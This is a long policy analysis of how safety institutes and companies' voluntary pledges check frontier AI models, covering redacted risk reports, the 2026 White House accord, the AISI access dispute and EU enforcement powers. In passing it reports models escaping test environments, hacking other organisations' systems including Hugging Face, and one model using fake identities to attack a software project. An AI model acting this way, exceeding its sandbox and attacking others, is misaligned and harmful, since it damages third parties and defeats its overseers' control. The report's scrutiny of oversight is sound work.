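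The company has a serious reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help less careful developers and might add to the danger that METR was there to assess. But it would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the redactions protect the company's profits too, and an outsider can't tell which cuts were necessary. Brinsa (2026) complained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

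In an example from Brinsa, Anthropic's public report stated that the company's research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.5.

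METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold and prepared the evidence for its own verdict, and METR needed access to the private report to question that verdict. A government institute could do the same work and read the redacted evidence in confidence, but only if the company gave it access.

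## Do companies keep the promises their chief executives sign?

AI companies have a mixed record on their collective safety promises. Most of the leading American developers published safety frameworks after promising to, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each let the British institute test a model before release. But some of that testing came late, and several promises were worded too loosely for outsiders to tell whether the companies kept them.

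Apart from the agreements that individual companies have signed with governments, three pledges matter most.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main promises | Testing before release, protection of model weights, public reports on new models | A published safety framework that sets limits on risk | Internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits, board oversight |
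| Deadline | None | The Paris AI summit, February 2025 | None at signing; first dates agreed in December 2026 |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Auditors that the companies hire, and committees of their own boards |

### The White House commitments of July 2023

President Biden's White House announced the first pledge two months after Sunak met the three chief executives in Downing Street. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI joined at the start. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined the next summer.

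Four of the companies' eight commitments overlap with a safety institute's work: testing models before release, partly with independent experts; sharing information about risks with governments and each other; protecting unreleased model weights from theft; and publishing a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. The other four were to give outsiders ways to report flaws, mark AI-generated content, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change.

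The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force, so none of the promises had a deadline.

The most thorough check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

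A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights, though it may have done so. Companies also have a better excuse for silence about security than about any other subject, since describing their defences in detail would help a thief. But a company can name a security standard and publish an outside firm's confirmation that it meets the standard without revealing much. A company that publishes a good policy and then ignores it can also score higher than it should. OpenAI's 83% shows that it had disclosed a lot, but is weaker evidence of how it behaved.

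### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain and South Korea announced the second pledge at a summit in Seoul, six months after the Bletchley Park summit. The first 16 signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. AGORA, which archived the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), classes the pledge as applying mainly to the private sector.

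Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risks enough. This promise was much stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. Companies also had to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks, if at all.

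Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by 2025. The deadline seems to have helped, since several of them, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI had published only a draft by the summit. It promised a final version within three months and missed that deadline by about three months.

Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos scored these twelve documents in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

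The criteria demand more than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. But the researchers also found a gap that bears directly on the pledge, which is that companies generally failed to specify the level of ability at which they would pause development. Without that level, an outsider can't tell when a company has reached the point where it promised to stop.

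Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would announce any such adjustment publicly. The reasoning is understandable, since holding back alone might achieve little. But if every company has such a clause, one careless competitor could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

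### The testing that Britain was promised

The promises the British institute relied on were Sunak's June 2023 announcement of "early or priority access" and the agreement at Bletchley Park that November to work together on testing. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and how it would give feedback. Two months later, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that most of the leading companies still had not let the institute test their models before release.

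The companies' replies were fairly frank, and neither Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, nor Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, denied that there was a problem. Clark told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Clegg objected to companies having to satisfy a different set of testers in each country.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all provided early access by the end of the year, so they were late. It is harder to say that they broke a promise, because Sunak's wording set no start date. No comparable early test of a Meta model has become public.

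The 2025 dispute was over one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google made available to the public on 25 March. Google published its first safety document for the model 22 days later. It said at the time that it considered the March version experimental and had already done its own safety testing.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. TIME reported that Google had given Gemini 2.5 to AISI only after releasing it in March. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by AISI and other outside testers.

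Both sides could cite the Seoul commitments, which were to assess risks before deploying a model and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google had done its own tests first, and AISI did eventually get the model. The critics' case depends on counting an experimental version that anyone could use as a deployment. That seems the more natural reading, because calling a model "experimental" doesn't make its abilities less dangerous. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public gets access, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. The memorandum Google DeepMind signed with Britain that December still did not settle whether AISI would get models before release.

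### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and then published an agreement that he and six of them had signed. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is two pages long, with one page for signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

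Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at its developer conference that day. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that more than a dozen chief executives attended the White House meeting. Most of them therefore left without signing. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

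Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the terms in most detail. They begin from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company then promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
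2. **An internal team.** Separate staff check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The promise about hacking is the most concrete. It followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems during tests. It is also very demanding if "ensure" is read literally, because a single repeat would break it.

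The second layer depends on how much power the internal team gets. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* adds that the executives had called for faster testing, according to company emails, and that the testing went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI evidently had staff who saw the problem. A team like the one in the accord might have helped if it had the power to stop a test, but the companies promised only to "empower" it, without listing its powers.

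The outside auditor assesses only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so weak controls could pass. An institute such as AISI instead tries to make the model produce something dangerous, whatever the company intended. The audits could still be valuable, because an auditor with access to internal records might find monitoring failures that outside testing could not.

The results go to the board committee. Under the accord, the four layers are supposed to give customers and the public confidence that the technology is working as intended, but none requires a company to publish an auditor's findings. Board independence also varies. OpenAI already has a safety committee, which can ask to delay a release. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

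The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and acknowledged that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to regard it as closer to finished, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

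### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The White House announced no way of enforcing it, so a company that breaks it can expect criticism, perhaps from the president himself, but no penalty under the accord. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, mentioned "consequences" for companies that fall short, without explaining what they would be.

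Trump also doubted that outsiders could check the models, saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies to deal with people who misuse AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so would be the obvious agency to pursue a broken public promise.

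A president's displeasure may still matter a good deal to companies that want government contracts and permission to build data centres, but only while he stays interested. The companies also have influence over him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation doesn't show that OpenAI would get lenient treatment, but it gives the public a reason to want someone other than the White House to check whether companies keep their promises.

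Companies face some legal pressure from outside the accord. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines if they don't. This makes much of the Seoul promise a legal duty for those companies. OpenAI also faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face hack. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, argues that the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies.

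Londono (2026) is less critical of the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. He calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The planned board, and CAISI's missing role

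Trump said after the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He did not name any members or explain what the board could do to a company that ignored it.

So far the administration has followed up the accord through a different body, an AI task force it calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days started then, they end on 12 February 2027. The task force began by commissioning a report on AI risks from the president's science and technology council, which Sacks co-chairs. It isn't clear whether Trump still wants a separate board.

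None of the four layers gives CAISI a role. The accord allows for an outside "auditor or evaluator", which might conceivably have included a government centre, but in December the companies agreed to "hire" their auditors, and CAISI is not for hire. The centre can still test models under its own agreements with some of the signatories. Its results could be a useful check on the auditors, since a company whose controls had passed an audit would face questions if CAISI's testers got past them.

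The companies may create their own body to check on them. The day before the signing, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies were planning a body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body without those powers would share little with FINRA beyond being funded by the companies it oversees.

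### What has happened since

For nine weeks the accord had no dates. On 3 December, representatives of the six companies met Clayton's task force and agreed on the first ones. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them from the White House's statement:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
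| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have its independent directors meet and review whether it is keeping to the accord |

The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, so a company whose directors meet in March could fairly argue that it had aimed for January.

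There are larger gaps too. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. They also have no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. The task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This is probably more convenient than six separate conversations, but officials could find it harder to see which company is falling behind.

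It is too early to say whether the companies will meet these dates. Anthropic and OpenAI may need to do little new work to meet the December and January deadlines, because Anthropic already has METR's evaluators working inside the company and OpenAI already has its board committee.

Companies continue to sign new pledges. King Charles's meeting with AI leaders in Scotland ended without commitments in September, but it has now produced the Dumfries House Principles. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that runs conferences, drafted the ten principles. They call for "a human-centred approach" to developing AI, a phrase so broad that two companies could sign up to it and do entirely different things.

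### What makes a promise checkable

An outsider can check a promise most easily when the company has named a specific action, set a date, named someone to verify it, and agreed to publish the result. The promises made since 2023 differ a good deal on these points.

| Promise | Specific action? | Date? | Named verifier? | Published result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights (2023) | No standard set | No | No | Not required |
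| Publish a safety framework (2024) | Yes | Yes | No, but anyone can look | Yes, the framework itself |
| Give Britain "early or priority access" (2023) | No | No | AISI would know | Not required |
| Hire an external auditor (2026) | Yes | Yes | No | Not required |
| Have the controls audited (2026) | Partly | No | An auditor the company chooses | Not required |

Publishing a framework is the only promise in the table that the public could check without help. Outsiders noticed within days when xAI missed its own deadline for a final version. But after two years of promises to protect model weights, researchers still could not tell how well 11 of the 16 companies were protecting them.

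A precise promise doesn't help much if outsiders can't see whether the company kept it. In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually exact promise for this industry, to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI had published no figures that would have let outsiders check this earlier, and by then it had disbanded the team.

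A checkable promise can be trivial. Twelve companies published frameworks, and the best scored 35%. Any of the six signatories can hire an auditor by December 31 and give that auditor very little to examine. Governments that push for precise promises may therefore get easy ones, while harder promises, such as stopping development when the risks are too high, may stay vague because companies are unwilling to make specific commitments.

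The auditing promise could be checkable and worthwhile if each company named its auditor, gave a date for the first report, and published the auditor's conclusions with a note of anything the company had removed. METR's work at Anthropic already comes fairly close, since METR can publish its conclusions and list the important evidence it has to leave out.

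## What can a safety institute do when access is withheld?

An institute without legal powers has few good responses when it can't get access to a model. It can keep asking in private, make the refusal public, test the model after release, work with the institute in the company's home country, or ask ministers to step in. AISI faced this problem in autumn 2026, when the US government asked American companies to keep their new models from British testers.

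### The dispute of September and October 2026

According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had skipped this step. The company gave no reason. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not linked the decision to AISI's tests in July, when the previous model, Mythos 5, used fake identities to attack a real software project. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic lost confidence in AISI, although the institute's security failed in those tests.

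Anthropic hinted at another explanation in its launch announcement. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the company as saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier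 model".

That last claim seems to conflict with what happened in April, when AISI tested Mythos Preview and published its findings within a week of Anthropic's announcement. Perhaps American testers also went first then, and finished so quickly that no one in London noticed a rule requiring it.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The newspaper said the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister (cited in Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

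Some of this story is much better supported than the rest.

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | De Zoete's acknowledgement and Anthropic's announcement | Firm |
| The White House asked companies to hold models back | Unnamed sources in Politico; a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg | Fairly firm, though the White House did not reply to either outlet |
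| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Politico's reporting and the wording of the announcement | Likely; Anthropic declined to comment |
| AISI also missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | One news report's reading of the Politico story | Uncertain |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Likely, given what AISI tested in November |
| Narayan's lobbying changed its mind | The Telegraph | Plausible, but hard to check |

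The fourth claim comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Kelly understood the request to cover the models launched that week, but neither company had replied to him when he published. The third claim has a timing problem. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) covered Anthropic's decision on 9 September, 15 days before anyone reported a White House request. Officials may well have made the request earlier, but nobody has published its date.

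### Has access resumed?

AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. This test is better evidence of access than the October newspaper story, because President Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about the reversal, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

The position is less clear with Anthropic. AISI does not seem to have published a test of Mythos 5.1 or of any later Anthropic model before its release. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examines why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that AISI already had, attempted the attack in July. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis. The two organisations were evidently still in contact, but this does not show that Anthropic was sharing new models.

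Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the gap was at least 32 days if it received nothing in between. The next known pre-release test began on 10 November, 62 days after the first reports. AISI may have tested other models sooner without announcing it.

### When a company's home government objects

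Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appeared to strongly support outside testing. He had signed a memorandum with Britain in 2025, and on 12 September 2026, three days after the reports about Mythos 5.1, he published an essay asking for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic had also said that it wanted to widen access to its new model, but AISI still didn't have access.

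A chief executive has to consider what his own government can do to the company, as well as what he wants the company to do. According to Bloomberg, the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. After that, Anthropic had good reason to treat a White House request almost as an instruction.

Politico describes only a request from the White House, while Butcher's newsletter describes an order and a ban. The difference matters for judging Anthropic. If the White House gave an order, Amodei's goodwill was irrelevant, but if it made a request, he could have refused and chose not to, perhaps sensibly. A request may also have been a convenient excuse for Anthropic to skip a test it didn't want. AISI could not easily tell from the outside which of these happened, and Anthropic's refusal to comment didn't help.

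The American position had some logic, since a model that is very good at finding security flaws will find them in American government systems, and officials would want to repair those before anyone else can look for them. But the model would also find flaws in British systems. While Britain waited, its testers could not warn ministers about what the model could do, and organisations outside the United States could not use it to check their own defences.

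### Persuasion and publicity

Asking again in private takes the least effort and is usually the first response. It works best when a company is willing in principle to give access but disagrees about the terms. In 2023, for example, officials and companies settled their differences over model weights and logs this way. In September 2026 it was less likely to work, because the people AISI knew best worked for Anthropic and the objection came from the White House. Private talks also have no deadline, so they may continue past the planned launch date.

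A more forceful option is to publicize the refusal. In May 2024, after Politico reported that AISI could not get some models before release, the House of Commons science committee raised the problem, according to Computer Weekly. UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reports that the committee's chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to publicly name every developer that failed to hand over its models for early testing.

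Publicly naming companies that refuse access would hurt some more than others. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful, so a public refusal is embarrassing for it. The September reports led to a question to the prime minister in the Commons but, as far as outsiders can tell, not to a test. A company can also answer that its own government asked it to wait, which shifts the blame to a government beyond a British institute's reach. And an institute can name only the models it knows about, while companies keep some of their strongest models for internal use.

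Publishing a regular list would probably work better than accusing a company of withholding access. If the list showed, for every major launch, whether AISI had received the model beforehand, people would notice when it hadn't, without a separate announcement. AISI would have to start the list while relations were good, since a company would see a list begun during a dispute as an attack.

### Testing late, or with somebody else

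AISI can always test a model once it is on sale. It could have bought access to Opus 5.5 and the two new GPT-6 models, but customers get the version with its safeguards on, and by then attackers have it too. AISI couldn't even buy access to Mythos 5.1 at first, because Anthropic offered it only to selected American organisations. Companies may put the tightest restrictions on the models that most need testing, so an institute can't rely on buying access.

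A safety institute can study older models as a partial substitute. AISI could learn something about how the next model might misbehave from its October study of Mythos 5, which required no new access. But it couldn't learn from that study what new capabilities Mythos 5.1 had.

Working with the American centre, CAISI, is a better option if Washington mainly cares about going first. British and American testers examined models together in 2024, and joint tests would let them start on the same day. If the Americans test first, AISI gets only the time they leave. Suppose a company hands over a model 30 days before launch, the most that Trump's June order allows the US government. If the American review takes all 30 days, AISI can't start until launch day. If it takes 14, AISI has 16 days left, which allows a two-week test and leaves only two days for repairs.

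CAISI can't overrule the White House, however. It could share its test results with AISI instead, but some of its tests take place in classified settings, and the White House could object to sharing results for the same reason it objected to sharing models. Britain would also be relying on another government's choice of tests.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access. It could help build Britain's private testing industry, for instance by turning its software, Inspect, into a standard tool and setting requirements for firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify those firms. They also want AISI to lead research on emerging problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. These projects are sensible, and no foreign government could stop most of them, but ministers wouldn't learn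 from them what next month's model can do, which was AISI's main purpose.

### Asking ministers to step in

Ministers can talk to the government that is causing the problem, which AISI's testers can't do with any authority. If The Telegraph's account is right, this worked in October. It is the only one of the five responses reported to have worked in this dispute.

The evidence for that success is thin. The account credits Narayan, but the change may have had other causes. American agencies may have finished testing the models that worried them. The administration also seemed to be softening more generally, and on 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, a change from Trump's usual dislike of binding requirements.

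Ministers also have other business with Washington, so a prime minister can raise access to one model with the president, perhaps two, but can't do so for every launch. Burnham wants the G20 to agree on AI safeguards during Britain's presidency in 2027, and he needs American support for that. But Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, describes press reports that Washington wants a "hands off" policy on international AI rules and has told other G20 countries so.

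### What the law allows

All five responses require someone else to agree. A law could instead give officials a right to access the model, as European Union law already does in some circumstances.

| | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials demand a model for testing? | Yes, for general-purpose models covered by the AI Act | CAISI cannot; it relies on voluntary agreements | No |
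| Can they restrict a model? | Yes | No general power under the testing framework, though the government reportedly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models | No power specific to frontier AI |
| Penalty for refusing access | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None under the voluntary agreements | None |
| What is under discussion | Investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Several bills in Congress | A law that committees of MPs and peers want; the government has not introduced one |

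### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) describes powers to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million.

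Under the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or when the documents a company has supplied aren't enough to judge whether the company is following the rules. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses can be fined even if its model is safe. AISI has no comparable powers. But the Act doesn't require companies to submit every new model to the Commission for testing before launch, so even the Commission has no automatic early access.

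The first serious use of these powers may come soon. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked them how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

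Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these accidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. They would count an agent's escape from a laboratory test as part of the test, whatever the agent does afterwards.

There are reasonable arguments against applying the exemption. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes a test in which an agent broke into a real company's computers, even if the developer meant the test to be a simulation. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to address serious risks from developing them as well as from selling them. The exemption is much harder to claim if the model was already on sale when the test went wrong. A court may eventually have to decide whether it applies.

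The outcome matters beyond these two investigations. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the EU's strongest powers apply only from release, by which time an institute would want to have finished its work.

A company could also stay outside the law's reach by keeping a model off the European market. If Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, it may never have put the model on that market, and the Commission might have had no more right to see it than AISI did.

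### Bills in Washington and promises in London

American legislation could strengthen CAISI, though it would do less for AISI. The bill that a House committee advanced in June would establish CAISI in law, but that alone would not give it a right to access every new model. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

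That standard is difficult to meet without first testing the model. Evaluators would not need a licence either, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules on AI before the 2024 election and, once in government, began drafting a bill on AI risks to public safety, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. More than two years after the election, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legal framework for frontier AI safety.

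Parliament had been pressing the government all autumn. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and whether he was considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth", in the words of Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

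In a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he didn't mention a bill. The letter is dated 23 September, the day before Politico reported the White House's request. Five days later he told Fortune that "testing is good but clearly insufficient", by which he meant that countries also needed stronger defences.

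The main legal change reported in October was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Butcher reports that it would tighten the rules on how companies that run critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The government could then learn sooner about an attack on a power network, for example, but the amendment wouldn't give AISI access to a model.

The business committee's report on 18 November listed ten gaps in Britain's approach, including no legal power to access models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, and no power to stop a model's release. It also noted that companies have no obligation to act when AISI disagrees with them about a model's safety.

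The main difficulty with a British law, as the committee recognised, is that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would be a strong incentive for a company with a popular chatbot but wouldn't affect models that companies aren't selling there anyway. A small market that sets strict conditions also risks getting new models later than its neighbours, and ministers who want British businesses to use AI would face complaints about the delay.

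### Would legal powers make good relations unnecessary?

The events of September are a strong argument for giving AISI a legal right to test models. AISI had a memorandum and two years of work with Anthropic, whose chief executive publicly favoured outside checks, but it still didn't get access to the model. With a legal right to test, AISI would no longer need a company's permission at each launch, and a company that refused would have to explain itself to a regulator or a court instead of declining to comment.

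The usual reply is that a useful test needs far more than a login, as AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 showed. Parliament could pass a law listing everything testers might need, but it would have to keep updating the list. A law drafted in early 2023 would probably not have required companies to share a model's written reasoning, because the models that made it so useful to testers came later.

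Companies can also obey a law without being helpful. An engineer told to do the legal minimum can answer each question accurately and let the time run out, without mentioning that the testers have the wrong version or that a safeguard looks weak. The Commission could fine a company for refusing access, but it would find it much harder to prove that the company's staff had held back this kind of help.

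This reply is right about the need for companies' help, but it is less convincing as an argument against legal powers, because companies have reasons to help a regulator that has them. An AI company that knew officials could delay a launch would have a good reason to send its best engineers to meet them, much as drug developers have with the FDA. Their discussions would then be about how to run a good test, because the law would already require one.

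Nobody has yet shown that compelled access works for frontier AI. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the real test of them would be evaluating a company against its will.

A British access law would not have fully solved the problem in September either. Amodei would have had a legal duty in Britain to share Mythos 5.1 while his own government was asking him not to. The law might have helped him, since a company can more easily tell the White House that it has to share a model than that it wants to. Or the White House might have turned its request into an order. Only the two governments could have resolved that conflict, for instance by agreeing that AISI is one of the "trusted partners" that can receive models early under the American framework.

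Burnham's international talks could produce such an agreement, but the G20 summit he will host in Manchester isn't until November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). If Anthropic keeps releasing models ten weeks apart, as it did with Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it will release four or five more before the summit.

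## Does dependence on good relations weaken the checking?

AISI examines the work of companies that can stop cooperating with it at any time. This might lead even staff who are neither corrupt nor timid to avoid a test that would annoy a company, keep an embarrassing result private, or drop a disagreement they ought to pursue.

Withholding a damaging finding can look reasonable. Suppose an institute has such a finding about a company's model. The director thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the company will stop sharing models if the institute publishes the finding, and the institute expects to test ten more of them. On average, publishing would lose the institute one future test (0.1 × 10), and a conscientious director might decide that publishing isn't worth that loss. But the same reasoning applies to every later damaging finding, so the public might never hear about any of them.

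The director may also be overestimating the danger. Companies get free expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined their models, so they have their own reasons to stay.

Officials feel pressure to stay on good terms with the companies, and after the 2023 argument over model weights they put good relations first. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME. He thought this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

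His remark doesn't show that AISI has gone easy on anyone. If testers decide not to ask a question, there is usually no public record of it. Outsiders can only look at who pays the institutes, where their staff come from and go to, and what they publish.

### What regulatory capture means

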